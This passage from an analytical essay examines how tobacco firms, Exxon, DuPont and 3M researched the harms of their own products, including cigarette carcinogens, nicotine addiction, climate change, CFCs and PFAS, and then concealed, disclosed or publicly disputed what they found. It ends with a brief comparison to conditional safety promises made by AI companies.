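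In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, R.J. Reynolds chemist Claude Teague reviewed the published evidence and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1956, while the committee was studying the mechanisms of cancer, Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, reported isolating several suspect chemicals from the smoke of Camel cigarettes, including benzpyrene, which is highly carcinogenic. He thought it logical to blame such chemicals for the smoke's carcinogenic activity and wrote that the company needed a way to remove them completely or almost completely.

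By 1959 Rodgman's laboratory had identified about thirty of these compounds, eight of which caused skin cancer in mice. Rodgman noted that other investigators had only just reported the first positive isolation of benzpyrene, about three years after the Reynolds report. Nobody outside the company had yet reported cholanthrene, another potent carcinogen on the list. Reynolds knew things about cigarette smoke before independent scientists did, in the years when the industry was telling smokers that it would use every scientific means to get all the facts.

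Brown and Williamson had a similar lead in research on nicotine. Glantz and colleagues showed in the 1995 papers that its parent company, British American Tobacco, paid a laboratory in Geneva to study nicotine's effects on the body in the early 1960s. In July 1963 Yeaman concluded, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The Surgeon General's advisers were then preparing the first official American report on smoking and health. The company considered giving them the Geneva research but decided against it.

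Lawyers later took charge of the research. In 1979 J. Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown and Williamson, suggested sending the parent company's scientific reports to counsel first, so that the company could claim attorney-client privilege over them. In 1985 he went through the research files, marked some biological and behavioural studies as "deadwood", and proposed boxing them up and perhaps shipping them to the parent company in Britain. He also advised that nobody in the department make notes or lists of what they removed. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for that advice, though lawyers may have many innocent reasons to review scientific papers.

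*The whole truth and nothing but the truth* (Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, 2005) uses Philip Morris's internal documents to reconstruct the history of INBIFO, a laboratory in Germany. McKee quotes more of the documents in *It's what you don't see that counts*. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, a vice president, complained that Philip Morris often heard about biological research on smoke only after it was published. He wanted the company to "obtain our own facts and data in biological systems", partly to avoid surprises. The chief executive, Joseph Cullman, had "serious reservations" but eventually agreed to contract research in Europe, which seemed unlikely to have "unattractive repercussions" in America.

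In 1970 INBIFO came up for sale. Wakeham recommended buying it as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". A Swiss subsidiary bought it so that the parent company's involvement would not be "unduly exposed". Philip Morris decided what studies to run, and Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor of environmental medicine, was the link between the company and the laboratory. From the 1980s Rylander received $150,000 a year in fees and other compensation, according to *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*.

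Philip Morris took elaborate steps to keep the research secret. When a researcher in Switzerland proposed sending samples straight to Germany, an executive refused, suggested a "dummy" mailing address if the existing route was unacceptable, and asked for every copy of the researcher's letter back. Thomas Osdene, the company's chief scientist, advised that telephone and telex were safe, that important letters should go to his home, and that he would "act on them & destroy". Ian Uydess, a former employee, testified in 1996 that hardly anyone at Philip Morris knew about INBIFO, and that the company seemed to contain an "inner company" for sensitive work on smoking and health.

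Between 1981 and 1989 the laboratory ran more than 800 studies of sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most of what bystanders breathe. In one experiment, rats that had breathed mainstream smoke, the kind a smoker inhales, recovered by the next morning, while those that had breathed sidestream smoke still had shaggy fur and made whistling and rattling sounds. On several measures, mainstream smoke had to be two to four times as concentrated to do as much harm. Rylander wrote to Osdene that one kind of damage in the animals' noses "has never been seen before".

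Little of this reached the public. INBIFO's staff produced 53 publications from 1972 to 1989, and McKee reports that only 16% of them (eight or nine) mentioned tobacco, although more than 95% of the laboratory's work was for Philip Morris or its Swiss subsidiary. The published research included studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, studies that cast doubt on a chemical marker of exposure to second-hand smoke, and findings that cigarette additives were harmless. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* (Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues, 2011) compared the company's later published work on additives with its internal documents and concluded that readers could not take the published work at face value.

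In 1990 advisers warned Philip Morris that it could no longer assume INBIFO's work was safe from disclosure. From then until 1998 the laboratory's staff published 76 papers, about 48 of them (63%) on tobacco. This roughly fits Dye's model, in which a firm gains less from staying silent once outsiders are likely to learn that it has information. A firm that consistently cared about bystanders would have had as much reason to publish in 1982 as in 1992. The timing doesn't prove that the warning caused the change, since second-hand smoke was also becoming a bigger public issue, but neither explanation suggests that the company published out of concern for bystanders.

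Diethelm and Rielle were both anti-smoking campaigners, and Rylander had sued them for libel in Geneva and lost. Their lack of neutrality is a reason to check their interpretation, but it hardly affects the quotations, which come from the company's own staff.

Through INBIFO, Philip Morris did the research in another country under another name, and so gained the knowledge without the legal risk. W. L. Dunn of Philip Morris could still write in 1980 that "no work is being conducted on biological systems" within the industry's laboratories. INBIFO also complicates Wagner's argument that liability makes firms choose ignorance.

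Philip Morris did pursue one sensitive line of research in the United States. In 1980 it hired Victor DeNoble, a psychologist, to study nicotine in rats at its research centre in Richmond, Virginia, partly to find a substitute that would act on the brain like nicotine but do less harm to the heart. DeNoble and a colleague, Paul Mele, fitted rats with tubes that delivered nicotine into the blood when they pressed a lever. The rats pressed it repeatedly, as they do for many addictive drugs. A journal accepted a paper on the results in 1983, but the company made the two scientists withdraw it. The company closed the laboratory in 1984.

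DeNoble gave this account to Congress in 1994, after Philip Morris released the pair from their confidentiality agreements. He said managers had feared the findings would hurt the company in court. The withdrawal of a finished, accepted paper is hard to explain as a budget cut, though former employees can have grievances and companies also close laboratories for ordinary reasons. The project is the closest Philip Morris came to showing concern, because it probably began with some hope of a safer product, but the company abandoned it once the results became a legal risk.

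### The 2006 judgment

In 1999 the federal government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research, under a civil racketeering law. During the nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler heard 84 witnesses in person, read written testimony from 162, and received almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 she ruled that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for fifty years (quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*).

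Much of the ruling concerned the gap between the companies' research and their public statements. They publicly denied that smoking causes disease while acknowledging it internally. They also studied how smokers of low-tar cigarettes make up for the missing nicotine by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers. These smokers therefore took in more tar than the advertised figures implied. The evidence suggested that for some time the companies understood this better than regulators or public health experts did, but they still used low-tar cigarettes to reassure worried smokers.

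Kessler also held that the companies suppressed documents and research to keep the public from learning the truth and to avoid or limit their liability. According to SourceWatch's *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco*, this included withholding their internal research on addiction from the public, the government and public health officials.

To prove fraud, the government had to prove intent. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court, reasoned that a corporation acts only through its employees, so its intent depends on what the officers who made, ordered or approved a statement had in mind. This is much closer to Quinton's view of groups than to List and Pettit's. The court also accepted that a judge may infer intent from a pattern of company research that points towards a particular conclusion. So research that a company cites to show that it cares about its products' harms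 can also be used in court to show that it knew about them.

The appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009, though it had to accept Judge Kessler's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong. Kessler found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. This gap is important in judging whether the companies cared about the harms, because changing the product is the most direct way to act on a bad result. Kessler also refused to order the companies to publish all the "health and safety risk information" in their files.

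The Council for Tobacco Research was by then closing, as the 1998 settlement required. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, the 2006 ruling barred the companies from rebuilding it in form or function.

### The companies' defence, and the scientists they paid

The companies' main defence was that nobody had proved the harm. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, said of lung cancer in 1953, "The fact, of course, is that it has not been so proved." That position was weak then but not absurd. The historian Brandt testified that scientists reached a consensus during the 1950s, while Judge Kessler held that they did not reach one until the Surgeon General's report in 1964. Since a historian and a judge could disagree about this fifty years later, some executives in 1954 may honestly have doubted the link, though such doubt is very hard to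 believe after 1964. Kessler also found that the companies were recognising the link in internal documents while they denied it in public.

Philip Morris's defence on addiction depended partly on how it defined the term. In 1994 it argued that a substance is addictive only if it causes intoxication, tolerance and withdrawal, and that smoking does not intoxicate. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* shows that the company's scientists expressed similar doubts internally. In slides from 1995 they called nicotine only one of several influences on smoking, along with psychological and social ones, and a 1996 paper pointed to people who smoke regularly but only socially. These scientists may well have believed what they wrote, and the fact that nicotine replacement often fails gives their view some support. But a habit can have several causes and still be an addiction, and doubts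 in the 1990s do not excuse the decision to stop DeNoble's paper in 1983.

Many of the scientists whom the industry paid did sound work. Academic researchers used the council's grants to study cell biology that had nothing to do with defending cigarettes, and journals published the results. Rodgman's chemistry and DeNoble's experiments were also good, and INBIFO's rat experiments gave the company important and accurate information. The problem was mainly who chose the questions and who decided what to release. Researchers have studied statistically, in reviews of passive smoking, whether the money also biased results on average.

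In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, an epidemiologist objects that the Justice Department listed one of his *British Medical Journal* papers among "examples of scientific fraud", a description he considers defamatory. The department was arguing a case and had reason to portray industry-linked research as a single fraudulent enterprise. A company can make cynical use of a study that its author carried out in good faith, so evidence of the company's purpose does not by itself show that the scientist committed fraud.

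### What the archive leaves out

The archive's coverage depends on which firms were sued. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* warns that the collections may not represent all the documents held by the defendant companies, and that they don't cover Imperial Tobacco, Japan Tobacco International or Swedish Match. *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China* found few papers from British American Tobacco's Chinese subsidiary, because it wasn't a defendant. Most of the documents that researchers find in the archive date from before 2002.

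Some of the companies' internal documents are missing. According to the Department of Justice's history of the case, the court found in 2004 that eleven Philip Morris executives "at the highest corporate level" had broken an order to preserve evidence, and fined the company $2.75 million. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* describes its findings as probably conservative because tobacco companies have a history of destroying documents. People tend to destroy what would embarrass them, so the surviving documents probably make the companies look better than they were.

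Other distortions in the document record make the companies look worse. Plaintiffs' lawyers ask for incriminating papers, and historians who know how many smokers died look for memos that explain the deaths. The study that counted 47 million pages in the collection draws on about 1,000 documents. In a collection that size from almost any large company, a determined reader could find a few heartless sentences. Hartnett's remark about negative results stands out largely because we know what the results were.

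The companies' conduct therefore matters more than the quotations. A careless memo can misrepresent a company, but buying a laboratory through a subsidiary, rerouting its samples and running 800 studies there required deliberate decisions. The companies also behaved similarly for several decades under different managers, a pattern that a biased search for quotations could not easily produce.

There is much less evidence from recent years. In *Keep it a secret*, Braznell, Laurence and colleagues (2024) examined 24 leaked documents from Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate, dating from 2012 to 2020. They argue that the companies still exploit science for profit, although Philip Morris International describes its science as transparent. Because whoever leaked the documents chose which ones to release, the documents are weaker evidence about the company as a whole than the court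 files are.

The hardest limitation to overcome is the lack of a comparison. To know how unusual the tobacco files are, a historian would need the private papers of companies that nobody sued, including some that found a danger in their products and quietly removed it. Courts have little reason to open these companies' files. Lawsuits and archives have exposed some oil and chemical company records, but those industries had different products and legal risks.

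## What Exxon, DuPont and 3M learned from their own scientists and what they did

The oil company Exxon and the chemical makers DuPont and 3M also studied whether their products were harmful, and their scientists mostly did the work well. There are fewer public documents from these companies than from the tobacco companies, but they cover quite different reactions to bad news. DuPont gave up one harmful chemical while keeping quiet about another, so it appears twice in this section.

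### Why Exxon studied the climate

In July 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect, in which carbon dioxide from burning fuel traps heat. One of his graphs showed the planet becoming hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. In March 1978 Harold Weinberg, an Exxon manager, wrote that climate research might be a chance to put the company's resources into "a project aimed at benefitting mankind", according to PBS's *Investigation Finds Exxon Ignored Its Own Early Climate Change Warnings*.

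Henry Shaw, who led the early research, made a more businesslike case in a letter to the president of Exxon's research arm on December 7, 1978. Shaw proposed equipping a tanker on the run from the Persian Gulf to Aruba and Houston to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea. Nobody knew how fast the oceans absorbed the gas, so nobody knew how much would stay in the air. Shaw also wanted to analyse about 100 bottles of old French wine. Grapes take their carbon from the air, and fossil fuel lost its radioactive carbon-14 long ago, so less carbon-14 in a vintage would mean more fossil-fuel carbon in the air when the grapes grew. The programme would cost about $8 million, and Shaw hoped the government would pay for the tanker work after the first year.

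The main reason Shaw gave was that Exxon needed to assess how the greenhouse effect might affect its business. For that it needed a credible team that could judge other people's research and "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". He also said the work would have "great public relations value". Shaw wanted to be sure that bad news reached Exxon's top management, which is a healthier attitude than that of Timothy Hartnett, the cigarette executive who worried in 1953 about how to handle negative results.

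An oil company that cared only about profit would want that too, since it invests in fields and refineries that last for decades. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, quote a 1980 communications plan in which Exxon staff said the research mattered because future public decisions "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion". A 1982 letter added that the research gave Exxon the credentials to speak with authority. Weinberg's is the only reason in these papers that has much to do with other people's welfare.

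Exxon dropped its large projects in the early 1980s amid budget cuts but kept a smaller programme of climate modelling. Most climate scientists expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5. Reginald Newell of MIT had suggested that the warming might be much smaller, because extra heat at the equator would evaporate seawater instead of raising the temperature. This idea would have been welcome to an oil company, and testing it was one of the modellers' first jobs. When they added the effect to a simple climate model, it reduced warming near the equator, but the poles warmed more and the global average stayed within the expected range. In September 1982 Roger Cohen, a laboratory director, reported this to headquarters and enclosed a timetable for presenting and publishing the work, subject to the company's clearance.

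The same year, Exxon gave its managers a blunter account in a briefing that it circulated widely but restricted to company use. The briefing warned of "potentially catastrophic events", such as a melting Antarctic ice sheet that would flood Florida and Washington, and said that preventing the warming would require "major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". It also said that big changes in energy use would be premature while the science was so uncertain.

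Up to this point Exxon's conduct looks good. Its scientists asked the right question, tested and rejected a comforting answer, told their managers, and prepared to publish.

### How accurate Exxon's projections were

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the accuracy of the company's forecasts. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, in 12 of these sources. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research. Supran and colleagues compared each predicted rate of warming with the actual rate, in most cases up to 2019. They called a projection accurate if the two rates matched within the margin of error.

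A forecaster can understand the climate perfectly and still miss the temperature, because people may burn more or less fuel than the forecast assumed. A second test therefore adjusts for forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre:

warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. Supran and colleagues found that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on which test they used and whether they counted several scenarios in one graph separately.

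| How projections are counted | Accurate on temperature over time | Accurate after adjusting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Each scenario separately | 10 of 16 (63%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Each graph or table once | 10 of 12 (83%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of assuming no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. If assuming no warming would have been wrong by 0.6°C and a model was wrong by 0.2°C, the model scores 67%. The company's projections averaged 67%, and a similar set of 18 academic and government projections averaged 69%. The average predicted warming was 0.20°C per decade for the company and 0.19°C for the others.

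The test slightly favors vague forecasts, since a projection with wide error bars is harder to prove wrong. It also involves some hindsight. Exxon's managers could not have known in 1982 that their scientists' graph would prove accurate, but they could know that the company's results agreed with those of nearly everyone else who had studied the problem.

So Exxon was not secretly ahead of outside scientists, as R.J. Reynolds was with its list of carcinogens in cigarette smoke, and five of the 12 Exxon documents with projections were published papers. Supran and colleagues' results mainly undermine what the company's leaders said later. In 2000 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent". The company's scientists had been making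 reasonable predictions since the early 1980s, and they never suggested that human-caused warming would not occur.

### What the company told the public

Journalists published many of Exxon's internal papers in 2015. ExxonMobil, formed by the 1999 merger of Exxon and Mobil, replied that it had "continuously, publicly and openly researched and discussed" the risks of climate change. It pointed to a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles and invited people to read the documents and make up their own minds.

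Supran and Oreskes accepted the invitation and sorted 187 documents by how easily the public could see them. They also coded whether each one expressed acceptance or doubt that climate change is real and caused by humans. One of them coded every document, and both independently coded a sample of 36, agreeing on the overall position in 89% of cases. The advertisements in the study were paid opinion pieces that Mobil and later ExxonMobil placed in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

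| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Of those, accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Newspaper advertisements | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertisements that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. In a typical one from 1997, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Two years earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, had found a human influence on the climate. Millions of people could read the advertisements, which cost about $31,000 each, while half the peer-reviewed papers had 21 citations or fewer.

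For their 80% figure for internal documents, Supran and Oreskes did not count doubts about whether the world was warming if they were expressed in 1990 or earlier, or doubts about the human role expressed in 1995 or earlier, because scientists could reasonably hold such doubts then. If those doubts are counted, only 17% of the internal documents plainly accept human-caused warming, 61% both accept and doubt it, and 22% only doubt it. Leaving them out seems fair, but it means that the 80% measures agreement with the science of the day rather than certainty. The contrast with the advertisements holds either way, because most of the internal documents at least partly accepted human-caused warming, while most of the advertisements did not, even though the evidence was stronger by the time they ran.

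ExxonMobil disputed the study in the journal that had published it. In *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Swarup (2020), a vice president at the company, objected that the sample contained less than 3% of the available advertisements and did not clearly distinguish Exxon from Mobil. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that most of the missing advertisements were about other subjects. They had since checked 1,448 of them, found that 4% or fewer took a position on human-caused warming, and concluded that the wider sample strengthened their result.

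This largely answers the sampling complaint, since a small share of all advertisements can still be nearly all the relevant ones. The objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies is stronger. Until they merged in 1999, the *New York Times* advertisements in the original sample were Mobil's and most of the internal papers were Exxon's, and one company's memos can't show that another company was insincere. Supran and Oreskes replied with a 1983 Mobil status report, which described possible warming of 3°F to 6°F and flooded coastal cities, along with "considerable scientific uncertainty". The report shows that Mobil knew of the danger, though it contains nothing like Exxon's research. The objection doesn't apply to what the merged company did. In 2000 it ran an advertisement titled "Unsettled Science" with a graph of sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, and Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist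 who had produced the data, called the company's use of it "very misleading".

Both sides had a stake in the dispute, though anyone can read the advertisements and judge for themselves. ExxonMobil had hired a communications scholar to criticise the 2017 study as part of its legal defence, and Swarup cited the criticism without disclosing the payment. Supran and Oreskes had given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund had helped pay for their original study.

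Both sides agree that ExxonMobil did not suppress its climate research, and Supran and Oreskes even credit the company with advancing the science. A search for selective disclosure would therefore have mostly cleared ExxonMobil, because its scientists kept telling other scientists the truth while its advertising department told the public something different.

No one could reasonably expect Exxon to stop selling oil in 1982, but it could have stayed out of the public debate or told newspaper readers what its scientists were telling each other. Instead, it chose to pay to spread doubt, and an internal memo from 1988 described this as a choice whose aim was to "emphasize the uncertainty".

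### DuPont promises to stop making CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. DuPont sold them as Freon and in the mid-1970s had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A single chlorine atom can destroy a great deal of ozone because it acts as a catalyst. Raymond McCarthy, a DuPont vice president, told Congress that the chemists' idea was "purely speculative" (Multinational Monitor, 1990).

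On June 30, 1975, DuPont promised in a *New York Times* advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that some of these chemicals caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. Soon afterwards, the chair of its board told a trade magazine that the ozone theory was "a science fiction tale". Greenpeace, which campaigned against DuPont, quotes both statements in *Du Pont*.

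Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into a programme in which academic scientists would test the theory. The companies used the programme to argue for delay, telling Congress and regulators that it was safe to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also warned that CFC-related industries added $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

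In 1975, before the US government restricted CFCs, the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them in its spray cans, and others followed. The United States ended most such uses in 1978. The National Academy of Sciences then predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer, and in 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the rules to other uses and eventually ban the chemicals. In response, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against the proposal.

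The Academy was surely a reputable source, but DuPont did not accept that its prediction triggered the promise. In 1979 the company argued that nobody had ever detected any loss of ozone and that the figures rested on uncertain projections. It was treating "evidence" as measured damage, which is a natural reading of the word but a poor rule for a chemical that stays in the air for decades. The British scientist James Lovelock had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere, so by the time anyone could measure the damage, much more of it would be unavoidable.

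DuPont's caution had some support for a while. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy cut its prediction to between 2% and 4%. But DuPont also stopped funding its research on substitutes, which suggests that it thought the lower estimate had settled the matter. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, explained that substitutes cost more and could never compete while customers could still buy CFCs. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) asks business students why DuPont did not combine science, innovation and cooperation with government in the early 1970s. Part of the answer is that DuPont had no market for a safer, more expensive chemical unless governments restricted the old one.

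### Why DuPont changed its mind

In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. The next summer, with CFC production rising, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, redid the calculations and found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. Senior managers accepted their advice that production should not grow, and in September 1986 the company came out in favour of international limits.

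Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial interests made this advice easy to follow. The two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price, and few rivals had the skill to make them. A company that sold a third as much at five times the price would increase its revenue by about two-thirds. Buyers would not object much, because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Steed also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted, and a treaty would bind DuPont's foreign competitors as well.

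In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production of CFCs. DuPont supported it, partly because the alternative was a faster phase-out under American law, but still said the science did not justify an immediate cut.

The events of early 1988 offer the best chance to tell DuPont's motives apart. On February 22 three senators challenged the company to keep its promise from the 1970s. On March 4 Heckert repeated the promise but said the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". In mid-March a scientific panel whose only industry member was McFarland reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, though Heckert gave no date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

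In those three weeks the evidence had changed from a forecast to a measurement, as the 1975 promise required, while the price of substitutes and the profit on CFCs can't have changed much. A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, but it would not prove much, because the company had already considered those effects in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe add that managers expected the panel's findings to speed up regulation, and that the head of external affairs wanted DuPont to announce first and get most of the credit.

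DuPont was probably willing to leave the business for commercial reasons, and the scientific evidence determined when it left. If DuPont had been acting only on the science, it should at least have continued its research on substitutes, given the Academy's prediction. But its refusal on March 4 would be hard to explain by commercial motives alone, because DuPont could have won more praise by agreeing to the senators' request at once.

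Later events fit the same mixture. In 1991, after new findings of faster ozone loss, DuPont moved its deadline for phasing out CFCs up to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). It also fought limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do, which it hoped would meet as much as 40% of future demand. DuPont didn't make all of the expected profit, because electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for its replacement and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs.

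Giving up CFCs benefited the world, but DuPont expected to make money by doing it. A firm shows concern only when it expects its good behaviour to cost it money, so we can learn little from this decision about whether DuPont would have accepted a loss to achieve the same benefit.

### What 3M and DuPont knew about PFAS

PFAS are a large family of industrial chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly ever break down. 3M made one called PFOA, or C8, and DuPont used it to make Teflon at the Washington Works plant, near the Ohio River. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared 39 internal documents, dating from 1961 to 2006, with the published research on PFAS and health. The lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained the documents by suing DuPont.

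DuPont studied the health effects of its products at its own toxicology centre, the Haskell Laboratory. In 1961 its chief toxicologist, Dorothy Hood, reported that chemicals used with Teflon enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". By 1970 the laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 it gave two dogs a single dose each of a closely related compound, and both died within two days.

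The companies also studied their workers. In 1978 DuPont's physician, Y. L. Power, was "disturbed" to find borderline liver results in 60% of 31 exposed employees, a group too small to prove anything. Power then found raised liver enzymes nearly four times as often in people who worked near Teflon as in those who worked elsewhere. DuPont had two outside laboratories repeat the tests. The laboratories' results were correlated, but each defined the normal range differently. Power and the company adopted the more permissive range, which let them conclude, without falsifying any measurements, that there was no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

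In 1980 the companies asked about workers' pregnancies. Of eight pregnancies at DuPont, two had produced babies with eye defects, one of whom also had a single nostril. A third baby had PFAS in the blood of the umbilical cord. About 3% of American babies have a major birth defect, so two or more in eight would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. That alone was reason for alarm, though not proof, and researchers had also seen eye defects in the young of rats given C8. DuPont moved women away from the chemical, which was sensible, and presented the move as a precaution. In April 1981 its prepared answers for employees included the statement that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont". The word "caused" may make this literally true, but the women concerned would still have wanted to know about the babies.

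In 1990, DuPont's scientists linked C8 to testicular tumours in rats. The next year, the company drafted a press release about C8 in groundwater near a plant, stating that the chemical had no known ill effects in humans at the levels detected. By 1994, DuPont knew that C8 stayed in human blood for years and that 3M had seen a possible increase in prostate cancer at one of its plants. An internal DuPont report that year recommended evaluating less toxic replacements.

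Gaber and colleagues give two figures for how long the companies kept what they knew from the public, 40 years and at least 21 years, which differ mostly because they define the period differently. The longer period runs roughly from the 1970 finding to 2011, when an independent panel set up under a lawsuit settlement reported links between C8 and human disease. Some information was public before then. In 1980, 3M's medical director published a paper on fluorochemicals in workers' blood, which reported no ill effects, and by the late 1980s outside researchers had found liver damage in animals and warned of a "severe health risk". The clearest concealment was of the births, since medical journals did not report such defects until more than 30 years later.

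It was also hard for outsiders to catch up. Gaber and colleagues found 595 papers on PFAS toxicity published up to 2002, of which only 66 appeared before 1980. Until at least 1990, independent laboratories could not buy the radioactively labelled C8 they needed to trace the chemical through the body. Hardly anyone outside the companies knew that they had tested the chemical, so Dye's explanation of why companies benefit from staying silent fits this case well.

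In 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making the chemicals behind Scotchgard, its fabric protector. Bernard Reilly, a DuPont lawyer, gave the reason in an email: "it is too persistent in the environment and gets into our blood". But 3M had known for at least 20 years that the chemicals got into people's blood. Something else must have changed by 2000, and a lawyer at another company is not the best source on what it was. 3M may have feared lawsuits or regulation, since a West Virginia farmer had sued DuPont over C8 in 1998. It may also have been responding to new research on how far the chemicals had spread. 3M deserves some credit for stopping years before DuPont did.

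By then DuPont expected trouble over C8 in local drinking water. Reilly wrote that the plant "recognizes it must get public first", and added "better late than never". In 2006 a DuPont vice president was still urging the EPA to announce that Teflon products were safe and that PFOA had no known effects on human health. American manufacturers did not finish eliminating PFOA until 2015.

The EPA took action against DuPont in 2004 under a 1976 law on chemical risks, which DuPont had helped to draft, for failing to report what the company knew. DuPont settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million in environmental projects. Its products involving PFOA brought in about $1 billion a year, so the settlement equaled roughly six days of that revenue. Later payments to more than 3,500 people who said the chemical had made them ill came to $670.7 million, or about eight months of that revenue.

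Gaber and colleagues studied 39 documents from a plaintiff's lawyer, which is a small and one-sided sample, as they partly acknowledge. They looked for six tactics known from other industries and found little sign of two of them, paying for favourable studies and sending favourable results to policymakers. They describe the companies' approach as "the production of silence" more than the manufacture of doubt. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other industry papers that describe a plan to "command the science", so a larger archive might show more of those two tactics.

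### One company, two chemicals

In March 1988, environmentalists and government officials were praising DuPont for giving up CFCs. That same year, its Haskell Laboratory wrote an internal report on C8 that listed liver damage, eye damage and high toxicity when inhaled, and DuPont did not publish it. The science was good in both cases, and if DuPont had consistently cared about the people its products might harm, it should have acted on both.

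One possible excuse is that different people made the two decisions. Heckert and the senior managers decided about CFCs, while Gaber and colleagues trace the C8 findings mainly to toxicologists, a company doctor, plant staff and lawyers. The board may never have seen those findings. If so, Heckert would be less to blame, but DuPont would have lacked a reliable way to get bad news to its leaders, which Exxon's Shaw had thought essential.

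The difference in incentives is a simpler explanation. DuPont could sell a profitable substitute for CFCs once governments restricted them, but it had no such prospect for C8 in 1988. DuPont would also have gained nothing by staying silent about ozone, because independent scientists could measure the ozone layer from the ground and from aircraft. Almost nobody outside the industry was looking for C8 in blood or water. Outsiders understood the climate as well as Exxon did, so Exxon had little to hide, but acting on the finding would have threatened its main business. It published its science and then argued against it. Smith (1998) compares the behaviour of several oil companies in the 1990s with DuPont's before 1986, when DuPont led the opposition to CFC controls.

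All three companies behaved much as a company simply following its interests would have. Some people in them may still have cared. Weinberg's hope of benefiting mankind and Power's unease about the liver tests both seem sincere, but those feelings had little visible effect on what the firms did when a finding threatened a profitable product.

DuPont's promise about CFCs had some effect, even if the company never meant it very seriously. DuPont did not say what evidence it would accept, who would judge it or how soon production would stop, which let the company hold out for 13 years. But the promise was public and tied to a kind of finding that scientists outside the company could produce. When the senators quoted it in February 1988, Heckert had to defend DuPont's position on the evidence, and he could do so only until the next report. Philip Morris's bolder promise of 1954, to stop business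 if it knew its product was harmful, came to nothing because the company could keep what it knew to itself. Some AI companies have now made conditional promises about safety, and for these too it matters what finding would trigger the promise and whether anyone outside the company can establish it.

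## How company-funded findings differ from independent ones

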